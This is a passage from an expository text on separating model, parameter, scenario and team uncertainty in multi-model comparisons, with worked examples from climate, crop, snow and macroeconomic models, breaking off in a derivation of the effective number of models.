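In most comparisons, each team submits a run with its best guess for every parameter. The spread shows how much the teams' best guesses and equations differ, but not how unsure each team is of its own parameter values. In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018) measured both with six integrated assessment models of the economy and climate.

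The researchers chose three parameters that every model could vary: population growth, growth in output per person, and how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide doubles. Each team started from its own baseline and moved each parameter up and down in the same steps. Five values for each parameter gave 125 combinations. The researchers also drew a million combinations from probability distributions. Running large models that many times was impractical, so they fitted a simple formula to each model's results and used it to calculate the outcomes.

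The total standard deviation of the warming reached by 2100 was 0.95°C, while the standard deviation of the six models' averages was 0.26°C. Anyone who judged the uncertainty only from the differences between models would have underestimated it by a factor of almost four.

The paper gives the role of model differences as a ratio of standard deviations, 26 percent for temperature. To compare these ratios with the variance shares above, one has to square them:

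| Quantity | Model averages' standard deviation as a share of the total | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| World output, 2100 | 14% | 2% |
| Temperature, 2100 | 26% | 7% |
| Emissions, 2100 | 38% | 14% |
| Climate damages, 2100 | 45% | 20% |
| Damage from an additional ton of carbon dioxide, 2020 | 80% | 64% |

The last row is the exception. Only three of the models calculate this damage, and their median estimates were $2, $15 and $18 per ton. The model with the lowest estimate uses a different formula to convert warming into economic losses. An official who uses one of these models to set a carbon price should worry first about which model to use.

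For the other quantities, the result probably understates how much the choice of model matters. When the teams raised the climate's sensitivity by 1°C, warming by 2100 rose by about 0.4°C in some models and by nearly 1°C in others. Gillingham and colleagues counted only differences between the models' averages as model uncertainty, so they included this disagreement, which is an interaction in Yip and colleagues' terms, in the parameter part. Gillingham and colleagues also suspect that the baselines are close together because teams revised them after earlier comparisons, in which case the comparisons themselves would have produced part of the agreement.

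The size of the parameter part depends on the distributions, and the most influential one came from a survey in which 13 economists gave complete answers about growth up to 2100. Its standard deviation is 1.12 percentage points a year. Growth that much faster for 90 years would make the world economy more than two and a half times as large. A narrower distribution would have given model differences a larger share of the spread. The distribution was also wider than the researchers expected when they planned the runs. The fastest growth rate the teams tried was only at its 83rd percentile, so the formulas had to extrapolate beyond that. In tests on two of the models, the formulas extrapolated well except in the far tail and for climate damages.

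### What the shares depend on

Changing the scenarios changes the shares even if every model stays the same. In the influenza example, suppose the organizer replaces the high scenario with one halfway between the original two, in which the models give 4, 5 and 7.5. The scenario share falls from 70 to 52 percent, and the model share rises from 24 to 43 percent.

The scenario's share of the uncertainty also depends on when the scenarios begin to differ. The scenarios in CMIP's fifth phase diverge after 2005 and those in its sixth after 2014, though both sets cover a similar range of emissions by design. Lehner and colleagues calculated that the scenario's share of the uncertainty in local temperatures for 2045 to 2054, averaged over the globe, was 65 percent in the fifth phase and 26 percent in the sixth. The drop is due partly to the later start and otherwise to larger differences between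 the newer models.

The scenarios' share of the variance will probably shift again with CMIP7. Warming by 2100 in the highest scenario has come down from 4.6°C to 3.3°C, according to bne IntelliNews' *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (2026), because the old high scenarios assumed that coal use would grow and renewable energy would stay expensive, and neither happened. IAMC notes that, on preliminary estimates, the lowest scenario no longer keeps warming below 1.5°C. With the scenarios closer together, their share should be smaller even if the models disagree as much as before.

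The calculation also gives every scenario the same weight, although climate scientists do not assign probabilities to their scenarios. If the health department gave the high scenario in the original example only a 10 percent chance, the total variance would be 3.32 instead of 8.92. Because the scenarios have no assigned probabilities, Lehner and colleagues also warn against reading the average over all of them as a best estimate; the average is no more likely to come true than any single scenario.

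The shares depend just as much on which models are included. If Model C's team had not taken part, the scenario's share would have been 94 percent and the model share 6 percent, with no interaction. *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP* (Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues, 2026) describes the contributors to CMIP's ensemble of opportunity as a mix of long-established centers and newer groups running adapted versions of existing models. Yip and colleagues did not regard such a collection as a sample of all possible models, so they treated their seven as the whole population under study. Their shares therefore do not estimate what an eighth model would have added.

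The "model" share in these calculations combines the effects of structure, parameters and teams. Modelers can isolate the effect of parameters by running one model many times with different values, but Lehner and colleagues could not separate it from the effect of the equations in CMIP because too few centers had made such runs.

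## Separating the team's choices from the model's structure

In most comparisons, only one team runs each model, so the comparison cannot show whether an unusual result comes from the model's equations or from the team's choices and mistakes. The study by Gillingham and colleagues only partly solves this problem, because it shows how each model's results change with three parameters but not what a different team would have done with the same model.

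To measure the team effect, an organizer needs several teams to run the same model on the same data. If they use the same version of the program, the equations cannot cause differences in their results.

### The calculation

Statisticians describe such results with a *random-effects model*:

result = overall mean + structure effect + team effect within structure

All teams that run a given model share the same structure effect, but each team has its own team effect. The team effect is "within structure" because each model has its own parameters, so a choice made in one model may have no counterpart in another. The method treats the models and teams as random draws from a larger population of plausible ones, which Yip and colleagues' calculation does not do. If the two effects are independent, the total variance is the structural variance plus the team variance.

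Suppose two teams run each of three influenza models. The results are in hundreds of hospital admissions:

| | First team | Second team | Average | Variance within the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Model B | 5 | 9 | 7 | 8 |
| Model C | 10 | 14 | 12 | 8 |

The variance within a pair is the sum of the squared distances from the pair's average, divided by the number of teams minus one. Dividing by the full number of teams would underestimate the variance with so few results. For Model B, the distances are 2 and 2, so the variance is (4 + 4) / 1 = 8. The team variance is the average over the three pairs, which is 6.

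The same formula gives 20.3 for the variance of the three model averages. Part of this comes from the teams, because averaging two teams leaves half of the team variance, which is 3. Subtracting that gives a structural variance of 17.3. Adding the full team variance of 6 brings the total to 23.3, so the teams account for 26 percent.

If only one team had run each model, there would have been eight possible sets of three results. The variance within a set also averages 23.3, and an analyst would have attributed all of it to the models.

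Six results give only a rough estimate of the team variance. If the team effects follow a bell curve, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 83.

### Thirty groups and 23 wheat models

Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues (2025), in *Why is there so much variability in crop multi-model studies?*, applied this method to three comparisons of wheat models, two with French data and one with Australian data. Thirty groups with 23 model structures took part, with 27 or 28 groups in each comparison. All groups received the same weather, soil and farming data, along with observed dates of plant development from some of the fields. They simulated how many days the wheat would take from sowing to each stage of development, including two stages that French farmers use to time their fertilizer.

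Each group did its usual *calibration*, adjusting its model's parameters so that the results fit observed data. In *The chaos in calibrating crop models*, Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues (2021) had asked the groups how they did this. On the Australian data, three groups with the same model all minimized the sum of squared errors, a measure of misfit, but they included errors for different growth stages. One group used only flowering and maturity. Another also used the start of stem elongation. The third included stages it had not been asked to predict. The same observations could therefore lead the three groups to different parameter values.

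Only three structures had more than one user, with two to four groups each. The differences among these groups provide the estimate of the team variance:

| Wheat variety | Stage | Team variance (days²) | Structural variance (days²) | Team share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache (France) | Stem elongation | 52.9 | 4.3 | 93% |
| Apache (France) | Heading | 26.8 | 9.7 | 81% |
| Bermude (France) | Stem elongation | 71.3 | 10.9 | 92% |
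| Bermude (France) | Heading | 36.4 | 12.7 | 80% |
| Janz (Australia) | Stem elongation | 102.9 | 45.7 | 66% |
| Janz (Australia) | Flowering | 47.1 | 48.4 | 49% |
| Janz (Australia) | Maturity | 30.3 | 90.7 | 24% |

The last column averages the shares calculated for each site and sowing date, so it can differ from the share implied by the two average variances.

On average, the teams' choices of parameters and calibration methods accounted for 69 percent of the variance. For stem elongation in Apache, the standard deviation due to these choices was 7.3 days. If the team effects follow a bell curve, two teams using the same model would predict dates more than a week apart about half the time.

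The groups had no data on when the seedlings emerged from the soil, so their simulations of emergence depended on default parameter values. The team share for this stage was only 41 percent. Wallach and colleagues infer that calibration creates more variation than differences in default values do.

Earlier studies had usually found that structure mattered more than parameters. In those studies, a single group produced many sets of parameter values for each model, for example by varying a fixed list of parameters within assumed ranges. Separate groups also disagree about which parameters to adjust and how to fit them, and the earlier studies missed this variation.

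*Proposal and extensive test of a calibration protocol for crop phenology models* (Wallach, Palosuo and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which 19 groups recalibrated their models with a common procedure. The difference between a group's results before and after recalibration shows how much they depend on the calibration method. A second estimate of the team share, based on this test, was also 69 percent. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the second calculation reused the structural variance from the first.

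The 2025 paper lists several other limitations. The results varied widely between stages and sites, and they cover only the timing of development. Simulating yield requires more calibration but also more equations, so the team share could be larger or smaller for yield. The groups were volunteers, and if they left out some plausible model structures, the estimate of structural variance is too low. The team variance was estimated from only three shared models, each used by at most four groups. Wallach and colleagues point out that they averaged over many sites and sowing dates, but the same eight or nine groups supplied the runs every time, so averaging only partly makes up for the small number of groups.

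The method also treats each named model as one structure, regardless of version. The 2023 test included three versions of the model APSIM. If teams ran different versions of the same model, the calculation would attribute any resulting differences to the teams.

### Assigning users to models at random

The wheat groups chose their own models, so differences between models may partly reflect who uses them. For example, experienced modelers may prefer one model and beginners another. Random assignment prevents this. *Uncertainty in crop model predictions* (Confalonieri, Orlando and colleagues, 2016) combined 20 users with five crop models in a randomized design. The users calibrated the models for maize, which modelers know well, and for rapeseed, which they have mostly ignored.

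For maize, the users' subjective choices explained 14 percent of the total variance in the results. The models' estimates of biomass, the total plant weight, differed significantly in only 30 percent of cases. For rapeseed, which the models simulated poorly, the differences between models were generally significant. Confalonieri and colleagues suggest that when models suit a crop well, differences between users can hide the differences between the models' equations.

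The 14 percent for maize does not contradict the 69 percent for wheat, because the maize study measured biomass and the wheat study measured development dates. Wallach and colleagues also divided the total variance in the wheat results into only two parts, structure and team, whereas the total variance in the maize results may have had other sources too.

### How modelers make their choices

Albanito, McBey and colleagues (2022), in *How Modelers Model*, surveyed and interviewed 20 modelers who had taken part in a comparison of farm and grassland models. Those models simulated plant growth and emissions of nitrous oxide, a greenhouse gas. The organizers released the data in five stages, starting with basic facts about the climate, soil and farming at each site and ending with the measurements the models were supposed to reproduce.

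In the first two stages, the modelers relied on their experience and on the results they expected. In the last three, most of them calibrated by trial and error, and only one consistently used a formal statistical method. Different combinations of parameters can fit the same data equally well, so the values a modeler reaches by trial and error can depend on the starting values and on when the modeler judges the fit good enough.

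The modelers also compared the inputs in pairs and rated which were more important. They largely agreed about the basic data but much less about the experimental measurements. Three of the 12 types of model had more than one user, and even people who used the same type disagreed about soil, farming and experimental data. Ratings of some inputs, such as soil temperature and the length of the experiment, also varied with the modeler's experience. Releasing more data at each stage did not clearly reduce the uncertainty of the combined simulations.

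The survey took place after the modeling, so it recorded what people said about their priorities, not what they did at the time. It cannot show that different priorities led to different results, but it makes the large team effect in wheat less surprising, since modelers have no agreed rule for many of these decisions.

### Mistakes in the snow comparison

Differences between teams can also come from mistakes. In ESM-SnowMIP, 22 teams ran 27 snow models at seven sites, from the Alps to the Finnish Arctic, using 97 site-years of data. Menard, Essery and colleagues (2021), in *Scientific and Human Errors in a Snow Model Intercomparison*, found the same weaknesses as earlier snow comparisons, such as errors in how much sunlight the snow reflects. The organizers had expected the additional sites and years to reveal which snow processes the models get wrong. The paper attributes the lack of progress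 partly to human error.

When a model's results looked wrong, the organizers encouraged its team to look for the cause and submit again. Teams resubmitted results for 16 of 26 models, some more than once. The organizers excluded one model because its team could not explain some very large errors.

The paper lists 14 kinds of error, seven in the settings and data files and seven in the programs themselves. These are some examples:

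| Where | Mistake | What the analysts saw |
|---|---|---|
| Settings and files | A team used the wrong weather file for one site | Identical results at two sites |
| Settings and files | A team used universal time instead of local time | Snow that reflected too much sunlight |
| Settings and files | All teams overlooked that two sites had a different starting hour | Mismatched times |
| Program | The program used the site's longitude incorrectly | Snow that reflected too little sunlight |
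| Program | The program limited snow to the equivalent of 1,000 millimeters of water | Amounts that never went above 1,000 |
| Program | The program accidentally cut off the snow surface from the air | Snow at a Swiss site that did not melt in some summers |

The paper states who noticed 12 of the 14 kinds of error. The project's analysts noticed ten and the modeling teams two, which is good evidence that outsiders catch mistakes a team misses. The wrong starting hour affected every model, so comparing the models would not have revealed it.

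In a few models, correcting the mistakes cut the error in the amount of snow to as little as a fifth of its original size. The team behind JULES, a British land model, resubmitted two versions several times before tracing large errors to one poorly documented parameter. The model's configuration files contain about 800 switches and parameters. Both versions were the official ones for use in the climate models of CMIP's sixth phase.

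Poor documentation made mistakes harder to find. Ménard and colleagues wanted to list how each model represents seven basic features of snow, with one reference per model, but they needed 63 papers and reports. Some teams gave the wrong references for their own models, and a few discovered that nobody had described parts of their models. In *Highlighted Paper*, an interview on the European Geosciences Union's blog, Ménard recommends that modelers publish how they develop their models, including the mistakes they make.

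In a comparison with one team per model, an undetected mistake looks like a difference between models. With several teams per model, the mistake shows up in the team variance instead, but the calculation can't distinguish it from a deliberate choice. Some of the 69 percent for wheat may therefore come from mistakes.

When teams resubmit, organizers should keep both the first submissions and the corrected results. The corrected results are better for comparing the models' equations, but the first submissions are a better guide to how far to trust a team that works alone, because that team would have published them uncorrected.

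### Judging a single modeler

The two variances determine how large a gap to expect between teams. In the influenza example, the difference between two teams has a standard deviation of about 680 admissions if they use different models and about 350 if they use the same one. If the effects follow a bell curve, a gap of at least 800 admissions would occur about a quarter of the time between teams with different models, but only 2 percent of the time between teams with the same model. A gap that large between teams with the same model is a reason to compare their settings and input files.

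When only one team uses a model and it reports an unusual result, the organizer can ask a second team to run the model with the same data but without seeing the first team's settings. If the second team gets a similar result, the equations or the shared data are probably the cause. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely the first team's choices or a mistake by one of the teams.

This check is more useful for some quantities than for others. For stem elongation in Apache wheat, nearly all the variation came from the groups, so a second group using the same model would have revealed most of it. For the maturity of the Australian wheat, three quarters of the variation came from the models, so a second group using a different model would have been more informative. In both cases, a model's good reputation does not show that a particular team's result is reliable.

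### Standardized calibration

If teams' choices cause so much variation, an organizer could make everyone calibrate the same way. The procedure the 19 wheat groups tested has two main steps. First, for each observed stage, the group picks a parameter that shifts the date by about the same amount in every field, such as the accumulated warmth the plant needs to reach that stage. The group must fit these parameters to the data, and then it lists others that might explain the remaining errors. A computer tests these candidates one at a time and keeps each one only if it improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity.

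Wallach and colleagues compared the common procedure with each group's usual method on fields whose observed dates the groups had never seen. The common procedure reduced the standard deviation among the groups by 22 percent and their average prediction error by 11 percent. About 60 percent of the groups became more accurate. For the Australian data, the improvement was small enough that it could be due to chance.

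A 22 percent lower standard deviation means a variance about 39 percent lower. If teams' choices initially caused 69 percent of the variance, the procedure removed a little more than half of their contribution. Some differences remained because the groups still picked their own default values and lists of parameters to test.

Whether the procedure removed noise or hid uncertainty depends on how people use the results. For any set of predictions, the average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. The error of the groups' mean rose only from 6.1 to 6.2 days, and the error of their median from 5.7 to 5.8. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the groups' predictions moving closer together.

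A farmer who relies on one group benefits, because a group picked at random is now closer to the truth on average. But someone who uses the median of all the groups gains no accuracy. Wallach and colleagues argue that the lower variability makes the median less uncertain, which is true in the sense that the median now depends less on which groups take part. However, anyone who reads the spread as the median's margin of error will now trust the median more, even though it is no more accurate.

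Standardization is easier to justify when data can show that one method works better than others. The wheat groups could test their methods on new fields with similar conditions. Nobody can yet test methods against the climate of 2100, so a common rule would make results agree without showing that the rule is right. Melsen (2022), in *It takes a village to run a model*, found that modelers' decisions depend mainly on circumstances such as time limits, colleagues and the facilities at their institute. She concludes that judging a result's robustness requires diverse approaches and openness about how modelers work.

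*The Terrestrial Biosphere Model Farm* went further and set up a central facility to control such choices across the models in a comparison. This makes it easier to compare the models' equations. But it largely replaces many teams' choices with one team's, and if that team makes a bad choice for all the models, the spread in their results will not show it.

The wheat groups avoided much of this problem by using their own methods first and then the common one. AgMIP's researchers have since extended the procedure to crop models with several kinds of output. A March 2026 seminar presentation from INRAE (2026), the French agricultural research institute, still described calibration as unsolved.

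## Finding out why models disagree: macroeconomic policy effects

Modelers who know that a disagreement comes from their models' structure still have to find out which assumption is responsible. Macroeconomists have worked on this problem since the 1980s because their models give very different estimates of how a policy affects a country's output. For government spending, economists express the estimate as a *multiplier*, the increase in output for each extra dollar spent.

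The researchers give every model the same shock, such as an increase in spending, and replace each model's description of the central bank with a common one. If the results still differ, they switch individual features on and off to see which one removes the difference.

### A worked example

Suppose a government spends an extra $1 billion. The people who receive the money spend a share *m* of it, which becomes income for others, who again spend a share *m*. Meanwhile, the central bank raises interest rates by φ for each extra billion of output, and each unit of higher interest rates reduces spending by *k*. In billions of dollars, the total is:

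output gain = 1 + *m* × output gain − *k*φ × output gain

Solving for the output gain gives:

output gain = 1 / (1 − *m* + *k*φ)

Two teams use this equation with different numbers:

| | *m* | *k* | φ | Output gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Model B | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.83 |

The gap between the two models' output gains is 1.17. If both models assume that the central bank does nothing (φ = 0), Model B's output gain rises to 1.67 and the gap shrinks to 0.33. Most of the disagreement therefore comes from different assumptions about the central bank, and the rest comes from different assumptions about how much of their extra income people spend.

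However, the size of each part depends on which assumption the analyst changes first:

| Order of changes to Model B | Closed by changing φ | Closed by changing *m* |
|---|---|---|
| φ first, then *m* | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| *m* first, then φ | 1.09 | 0.08 |

When the central bank reacts strongly, it cancels much of any extra household spending, so *m* hardly matters. Yip and colleagues found the same kind of interaction between climate models and scenarios. If the analyst had used Model B's central bank as the common one, the remaining gap would have been 0.08 instead of 0.33. A statement such as "household spending explains a third of a point" is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the common central bank rule.

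The central bank can matter this much in full-size models too. The economist Hagedorn reports a multiplier of 1.34 for government spending funded by borrowing if interest rates stay fixed. The same model's multiplier is 0.66 if the central bank follows a *Taylor rule*, which raises interest rates when inflation or output is high.

### The Brookings comparisons

*New Methods for Macro-Financial Model Comparison and Policy Analysis* (Wieland, Afanasyeva and colleagues, 2016) reviews several large comparisons that the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, coordinated from 1984 to 1993. The first, published by Ralph Bryant and colleagues in 1988, covered 12 multi-country models from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the Federal Reserve, other institutions and universities. The teams constructed common baselines and applied the same changes in government spending and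 monetary policy, but the multipliers still differed substantially. A follow-up in 1989 averaged the effects of US policies over 20 models, and the individual results again varied a lot.

The organizers had trouble finding out why the models disagreed. Some models simulated the economy year by year and others quarter by quarter. Some assumed that people expect the future to resemble the past, while others assumed that people foresee the effects of a policy. The models also included different random disturbances, which the teams often could not replace with common ones. Participants in another round, published in 1991, reported needing more than a year of meetings to agree on the inputs and make sure everyone's arithmetic was correct.

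A smaller comparison was more successful at explaining why models disagree. In 2004, Kenneth Wallis compared four models of the euro area and traced their differences mainly to how far ahead households and firms in each model look when they spend, invest and set wages and prices.

### One central bank for every model

Wieland, Cwik and colleagues (2012), in *A New Comparative Approach to Macroeconomic Modeling and Policy Analysis*, developed a way for a single researcher to compare many models. They built a public archive, the Macroeconomic Model Data Base, which contained 50 models in October 2011. By January 2020 it had more than 150, according to a press release from IMFS, the Frankfurt institute behind the project (*New version of "Macroeconomic Model Data Base" offers more than 150 models*, 2020).

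To add a model to a comparison, the researcher removes its equation for the central bank and inserts a common one. In its simplest form, this is:

interest rate = *a* × last quarter's rate + *b* × inflation + *c* × output gap + shock

The *output gap* is the difference between actual output and what the economy would produce if prices adjusted freely. In the original Taylor rule, *a* is 0, *b* is 1.5 and *c* is 0.5. The researcher also adds a few equations that convert the model's variables into common ones, for example by multiplying a quarterly interest rate by four, but leaves all other equations as the developers wrote them. Models without government spending are left out of comparisons of spending.

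In one test, Wieland and colleagues raised government purchases by 1 percent of output in three models of the US economy, using the same three interest-rate rules in each. Output immediately rose by about 1 percent in two of the models but only about 0.4 percent in the third, a small model in which households expect higher taxes and interest rates and cut spending at once. The choice of rule made little difference. This does not contradict Hagedorn's result, because the central bank reacts to the economy under all three rules and the test did not include fixed interest rates.

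The rule mattered more when the researchers cut interest rates by one percentage point. Under the Taylor rule, output rose briefly, and only slightly in most of the models. The other two rules keep the interest rate close to its previous level, so people in the models expected it to stay low for some time, and output stayed higher for two to five years.

One weakness of the method is that the shocks were identical only at the start. Each model uses its own estimate of how quickly an increase in government spending fades, so total spending differs between models. This explains some of the differences between their results in later quarters.

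Second, changing the central bank's rule may make the other equations wrong. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people adjust their behavior when policy changes systematically. For example, firms may have raised prices quickly in the past because the central bank tolerated inflation. A model that treats this habit as fixed will give misleading results for a stricter central bank. Models in which households and firms plan ahead reduce this problem but do not eliminate it. The risk is greatest when the common rule is very different from the one in effect during the period the modelers' data cover.

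### The dispute over the 2009 stimulus

In February 2009, during a deep recession, the United States adopted a stimulus package of $787 billion. A month earlier, Christina Romer and Jared Bernstein, two of President Obama's economic advisers, had estimated that a lasting increase in government purchases of 1 percent of output would raise output by 1.6 percent. They averaged the results of two models and assumed that interest rates would stay constant. From this they projected that the package would raise output by 3.6 percent by the end of 2010.

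John Cogan and colleagues soon put the likely effect at 0.6 percent, about a sixth of Romer and Bernstein's estimate. In their models, households and firms look ahead and cut their spending because they expect higher taxes. The central bank keeps interest rates constant for only a year or two and then follows a Taylor rule. In a second version, about 27 percent of households spend all their income as it arrives, and people expect interest rates to stay at zero for two years. This raised the estimate to about a quarter of Romer and Bernstein's. Because the new estimate reflects both changes, it does not show how much each contributed.

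Lawrence Christiano and colleagues then used a fairly similar model and found that the multiplier could be well above one when interest rates are stuck at zero. The two groups seemed to disagree about how zero rates affect the multiplier.

A comparison organized by the IMF helped clarify this. Coenen, Erceg and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of Fiscal Stimulus in Structural Models*, compared seven models that policy institutions use heavily with the two academic models from the dispute. In one exercise, the teams entered the entire planned path of the stimulus purchases into every model, so the shock was the same in later years too. They repeated this for three assumptions about interest rates:

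| Interest rates | Effect on output |
|---|---|
| Follow each model's own rule | Rises for two and a half years, by much less than the spending |
| Constant for one year, then the model's rule | Rises by less than the spending in every model |
| Constant for two years, then the model's rule | Rises by slightly more than the spending in some models, and by far more in one |

The one exception was the model from Christiano and colleagues. All the models held interest rates constant for two years, so that alone could not explain the difference. Coenen and colleagues suggest that this model differs because its prices are more flexible. When government spending rises, its firms raise prices sooner, which increases expected inflation. With the interest rate fixed, this makes borrowing cheaper in real terms, so people borrow and spend more.

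The web appendix by Coenen and colleagues gives the models' parameters, so this explanation can be checked against them. In the outlier, 60 percent of firms cannot choose a new price in a given quarter, so a firm waits two and a half quarters on average. In three other models that describe domestic prices the same way, the share is between 83 and 90 percent, which means an average wait of about six to ten quarters. The outlier is also the only one of the eight models in the appendix without households that spend all their income as it arrives. Such households usually make the multiplier larger, so their absence cannot explain the unusually large effect. But the models differ in many other parameters, so the direct test is to rerun the outlier with prices as sticky as in the other models.

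Wieland and colleagues think the comparison confirms Cogan's low estimate. Wieland was one of Cogan's coauthors, but the first two rows of the table do support this reading. The third row shows how much depends on how long interest rates stay constant, which nobody knew in 2009. The whole table would have been more useful to an official than either original estimate.

### Switching features on and off

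In an earlier version of *Clearing Up the Fiscal Multiplier Morass*, Leeper, Traum and Walker (2015) point out that Coenen and colleagues called it a robust finding that fiscal policy can have sizable multipliers, while Cogan and colleagues concluded from similar models and data that multipliers are below one. To find the causes of such disagreements, Leeper, Traum and Walker (2017) built one large model that contains several common types of model as special cases. Setting a parameter to zero switches off a feature and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

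For each version of the model, they drew 20,000 sets of plausible values for the remaining parameters and calculated the percentage of sets in which the multiplier was greater than one. They did this before fitting the model to any data on the economy's behavior, so the percentages show what each version tends to produce regardless of the data.

| Version | Multiplier above 1 at once | Multiplier above 1 over ten quarters |
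|---|---|---|
| Prices and wages adjust freely | 0% | 0% |
| Sticky prices and wages | 11% | 0% |
| Same, and some households spend all their income | 58% | 6% |
| Sticky prices and wages, and public spending makes people want to consume more | 84% | 49% |
| Sticky prices and wages, and public spending replaces private consumption | 0% | 0% |
| Sticky prices and wages, central bank reacts weakly to inflation | 96% | 67% |

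A team that uses the first version will report a small multiplier even if the true one is large. Adding households that spend all their income raises the chance of a large immediate effect from 11 to 58 percent, but most of the difference disappears within ten quarters. Anyone comparing two studies therefore also has to check whether they measure the multiplier over the same period.

In the last row, both the central bank and the government behave differently. The government does little to reduce its debt after the spending. Households then don't expect higher taxes or spending cuts, so they feel richer and spend more. The row shows only the combined effect of the two changes.

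When Leeper and colleagues fitted the most flexible version of their model to US data, the immediate multiplier was about 1.3 under both combinations of policies. Over ten years, the 90 percent range was 0.1 to 0.4 if the central bank fights inflation and the government stabilizes its debt, and 1.5 to 1.9 if neither does. The researchers had found the assumption behind the long-run disagreement, but they could not determine which version was right because both fitted the data almost equally well.

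The same approach would work for tariffs. Suppose a 10 percent tariff on all imports reduces output by 0.3 percent in one model and 1.5 percent in another. The second model might assume that other countries retaliate, or that the central bank raises interest rates because imports have become more expensive. The two might also differ in whether the government uses the revenue to cut other taxes. The organizer should first prescribe all three conditions for both models. If the gap remains, the organizer should next test features specific to trade, such as how easily firms can replace foreign parts with domestic ones.

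### Acting on the wrong model

Officials have to act before modelers settle their disagreements. The harm this can do depends on which model they trust and which is right.

Suppose output is $2 billion below its desired level, and the government wants to close the gap with extra spending. The government would need to spend $1 billion under Model A, which has a multiplier of 2.0, and $2.4 billion under Model B, which has a multiplier of 0.83.

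| Extra spending | Output gain if A is right | Output gain if B is right | Largest miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion (based on A) | $2.0 billion | $0.83 billion | $1.17 billion |
| $2.4 billion (based on B) | $4.8 billion | $2.0 billion | $2.8 billion |
| $1.41 billion | $2.82 billion | $1.18 billion | $0.82 billion |

If the government trusts A but B is right, the policy helps but leaves output too low. If it trusts B but A is right, output ends up $2.8 billion too high, which is further from the goal than if the government had done nothing. The policy therefore does harm in one of the four combinations of trusted and correct model.

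In 1988, Jeffrey Frankel and Katharine Rockett used the results of the first Brookings comparison to study what happens when two governments coordinate their policies, although each may believe in a different model and both may be wrong. In many of the combinations of believed and true models, the agreed policy made a country worse off than it would have been without coordination, even though both governments had expected to gain.

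### Policies that do tolerably in every model

The last row of the table shows another way to use disagreement, which is to look for what economists call a *robust* policy, one that performs reasonably well in many different models. Spending $1.41 billion is not ideal in either model, but it misses by only $0.82 billion whichever one is right.

Macroeconomists have applied model comparison mostly to central bank policy. The Brookings round published in 1993 compared general strategies for monetary policy. Targeting the money supply or the exchange rate did worse in a wide range of circumstances than targeting either total spending in the economy or the sum of real output and inflation. John Taylor describes this comparison as the testing ground for what is now called the Taylor rule.

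In 1999, Andrew Levin, Volker Wieland and John Williams searched for the best rules in four models of the US economy, including the Federal Reserve staff's large model. Their work was part of a comparison of nine models led by Taylor. According to Wieland and colleagues, the comparison's main result was that simple rules stabilized the economy almost as well as the best possible policy in each model and were more robust than complicated rules. A complicated rule can rely on details of one model, so it may respond to the wrong things in a model that lacks them.

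The participants disagreed on some points, such as whether a central bank should react to the exchange rate and whether it should keep its interest rate close to the previous one. In 2003, Levin and colleagues found that rules based on forecasts of more than a year ahead are less robust than rules based on current conditions or near-term forecasts. With a long forecast horizon, a model is more likely to have several possible outcomes, so people's expectations alone can move the economy.

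Athanasios Orphanides and Wieland later tested rules in 11 models of the euro area. Rules designed for one model often did much worse in others. A simple rule that changes the interest rate in response to current inflation and output growth did quite well across the models, although the researchers had not optimized it for any of them.

A robust rule is useful even if nobody finds out which model is right. But the tests cover only the models that researchers include. In the example, a third model with a multiplier of 4 would make $1.41 billion a poor choice, because output would rise by $5.6 billion.

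### Models from one tradition

Most models in the Macroeconomic Model Data Base are *New Keynesian*. In these models, prices or wages adjust slowly, firms have some power over their prices, and people form expectations that are consistent with the model. After the 2008 financial crisis, critics said that economists relied too much on one class of models. If the models agree because their developers learned the same theory, the same result from 50 of them may be little better evidence than the result from one.

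Some of the agreement is certainly built in. Wieland and colleagues acknowledge that the models more or less assume that a cut in interest rates raises output, so finding this increase in four models is not evidence that it happens. The timing is less obvious. In the Federal Reserve's model, the effect of a cut peaked in the second year, while in two newer models it peaked within two to four quarters. An older model by Taylor agreed with the newer ones, and Wieland and colleagues inferred that the Federal Reserve's model may exaggerate the delay. This argument is weak if it rests only on the number of models that agree, because Taylor's model is also New Keynesian. Evidence from actual interest rate changes would be needed to show which timing is right.

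Models from the same tradition do not always agree. The dispute between Cogan and Christiano involved two New Keynesian models. In 2015, five groups at the Federal Reserve applied the same loss of bank capital to five models of this general type, and the effects on the economy varied substantially. When such models do agree, the result does not depend on the features in which they differ, such as how they describe banks, but it may still depend on a feature they share.

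One such feature, which has turned out to be important, is that many models treat all households as a single household that can save and borrow freely. *The Intertemporal Keynesian Cross* notes that real households spend much more of a one-time increase in income than these models imply, and that most known results about monetary and fiscal policy come from such models. In the worked example, *m* would then be too low in every model, so all the multipliers would be too small, however closely they agreed.

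Models that describe households differently can also give different explanations of how a policy works. In a model with a single household, lower interest rates raise consumption almost entirely because saving pays less, so the household buys things sooner. *Monetary Policy According to HANK* (2016) uses a model in which households differ in income and wealth, and many have little money they can easily spend. In that model, most of the increase in consumption comes from higher employment and wages. A comparison of total output alone could have missed this difference.

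The objection applies less to the seven institutional models in the IMF comparison, because all of them include some households that spend their income as it arrives. The archive also contains a few models in which people do not look ahead at all. If a result holds in these models too, it does not depend on the assumption that people foresee the effects of policy.

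## Testing whether the teams are independent

How much weight to give agreement among models, such as New Keynesian ones, depends on how correlated their errors are, meaning how strongly the models tend to be too high or too low together.

Averaging models helps because unrelated errors partly cancel. If one influenza team overestimates hospital admissions by 100 and another underestimates them by 100, their average is right. But if both teams rely on the same overestimate of how fast the virus spreads, both results and their average are too high.

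### The effective number of models

Suppose *N* models have errors with the same variance σ², and the errors of any two models have the correlation ρ. A ρ of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and a ρ of 1 means that they are identical. The variance of the sum of the errors consists of *N* variances and *N*(*N* − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ²:

variance of the sum = *N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ²

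The average is the sum divided by *N*, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by *N*²:

variance of the average = σ² × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ] / *N*

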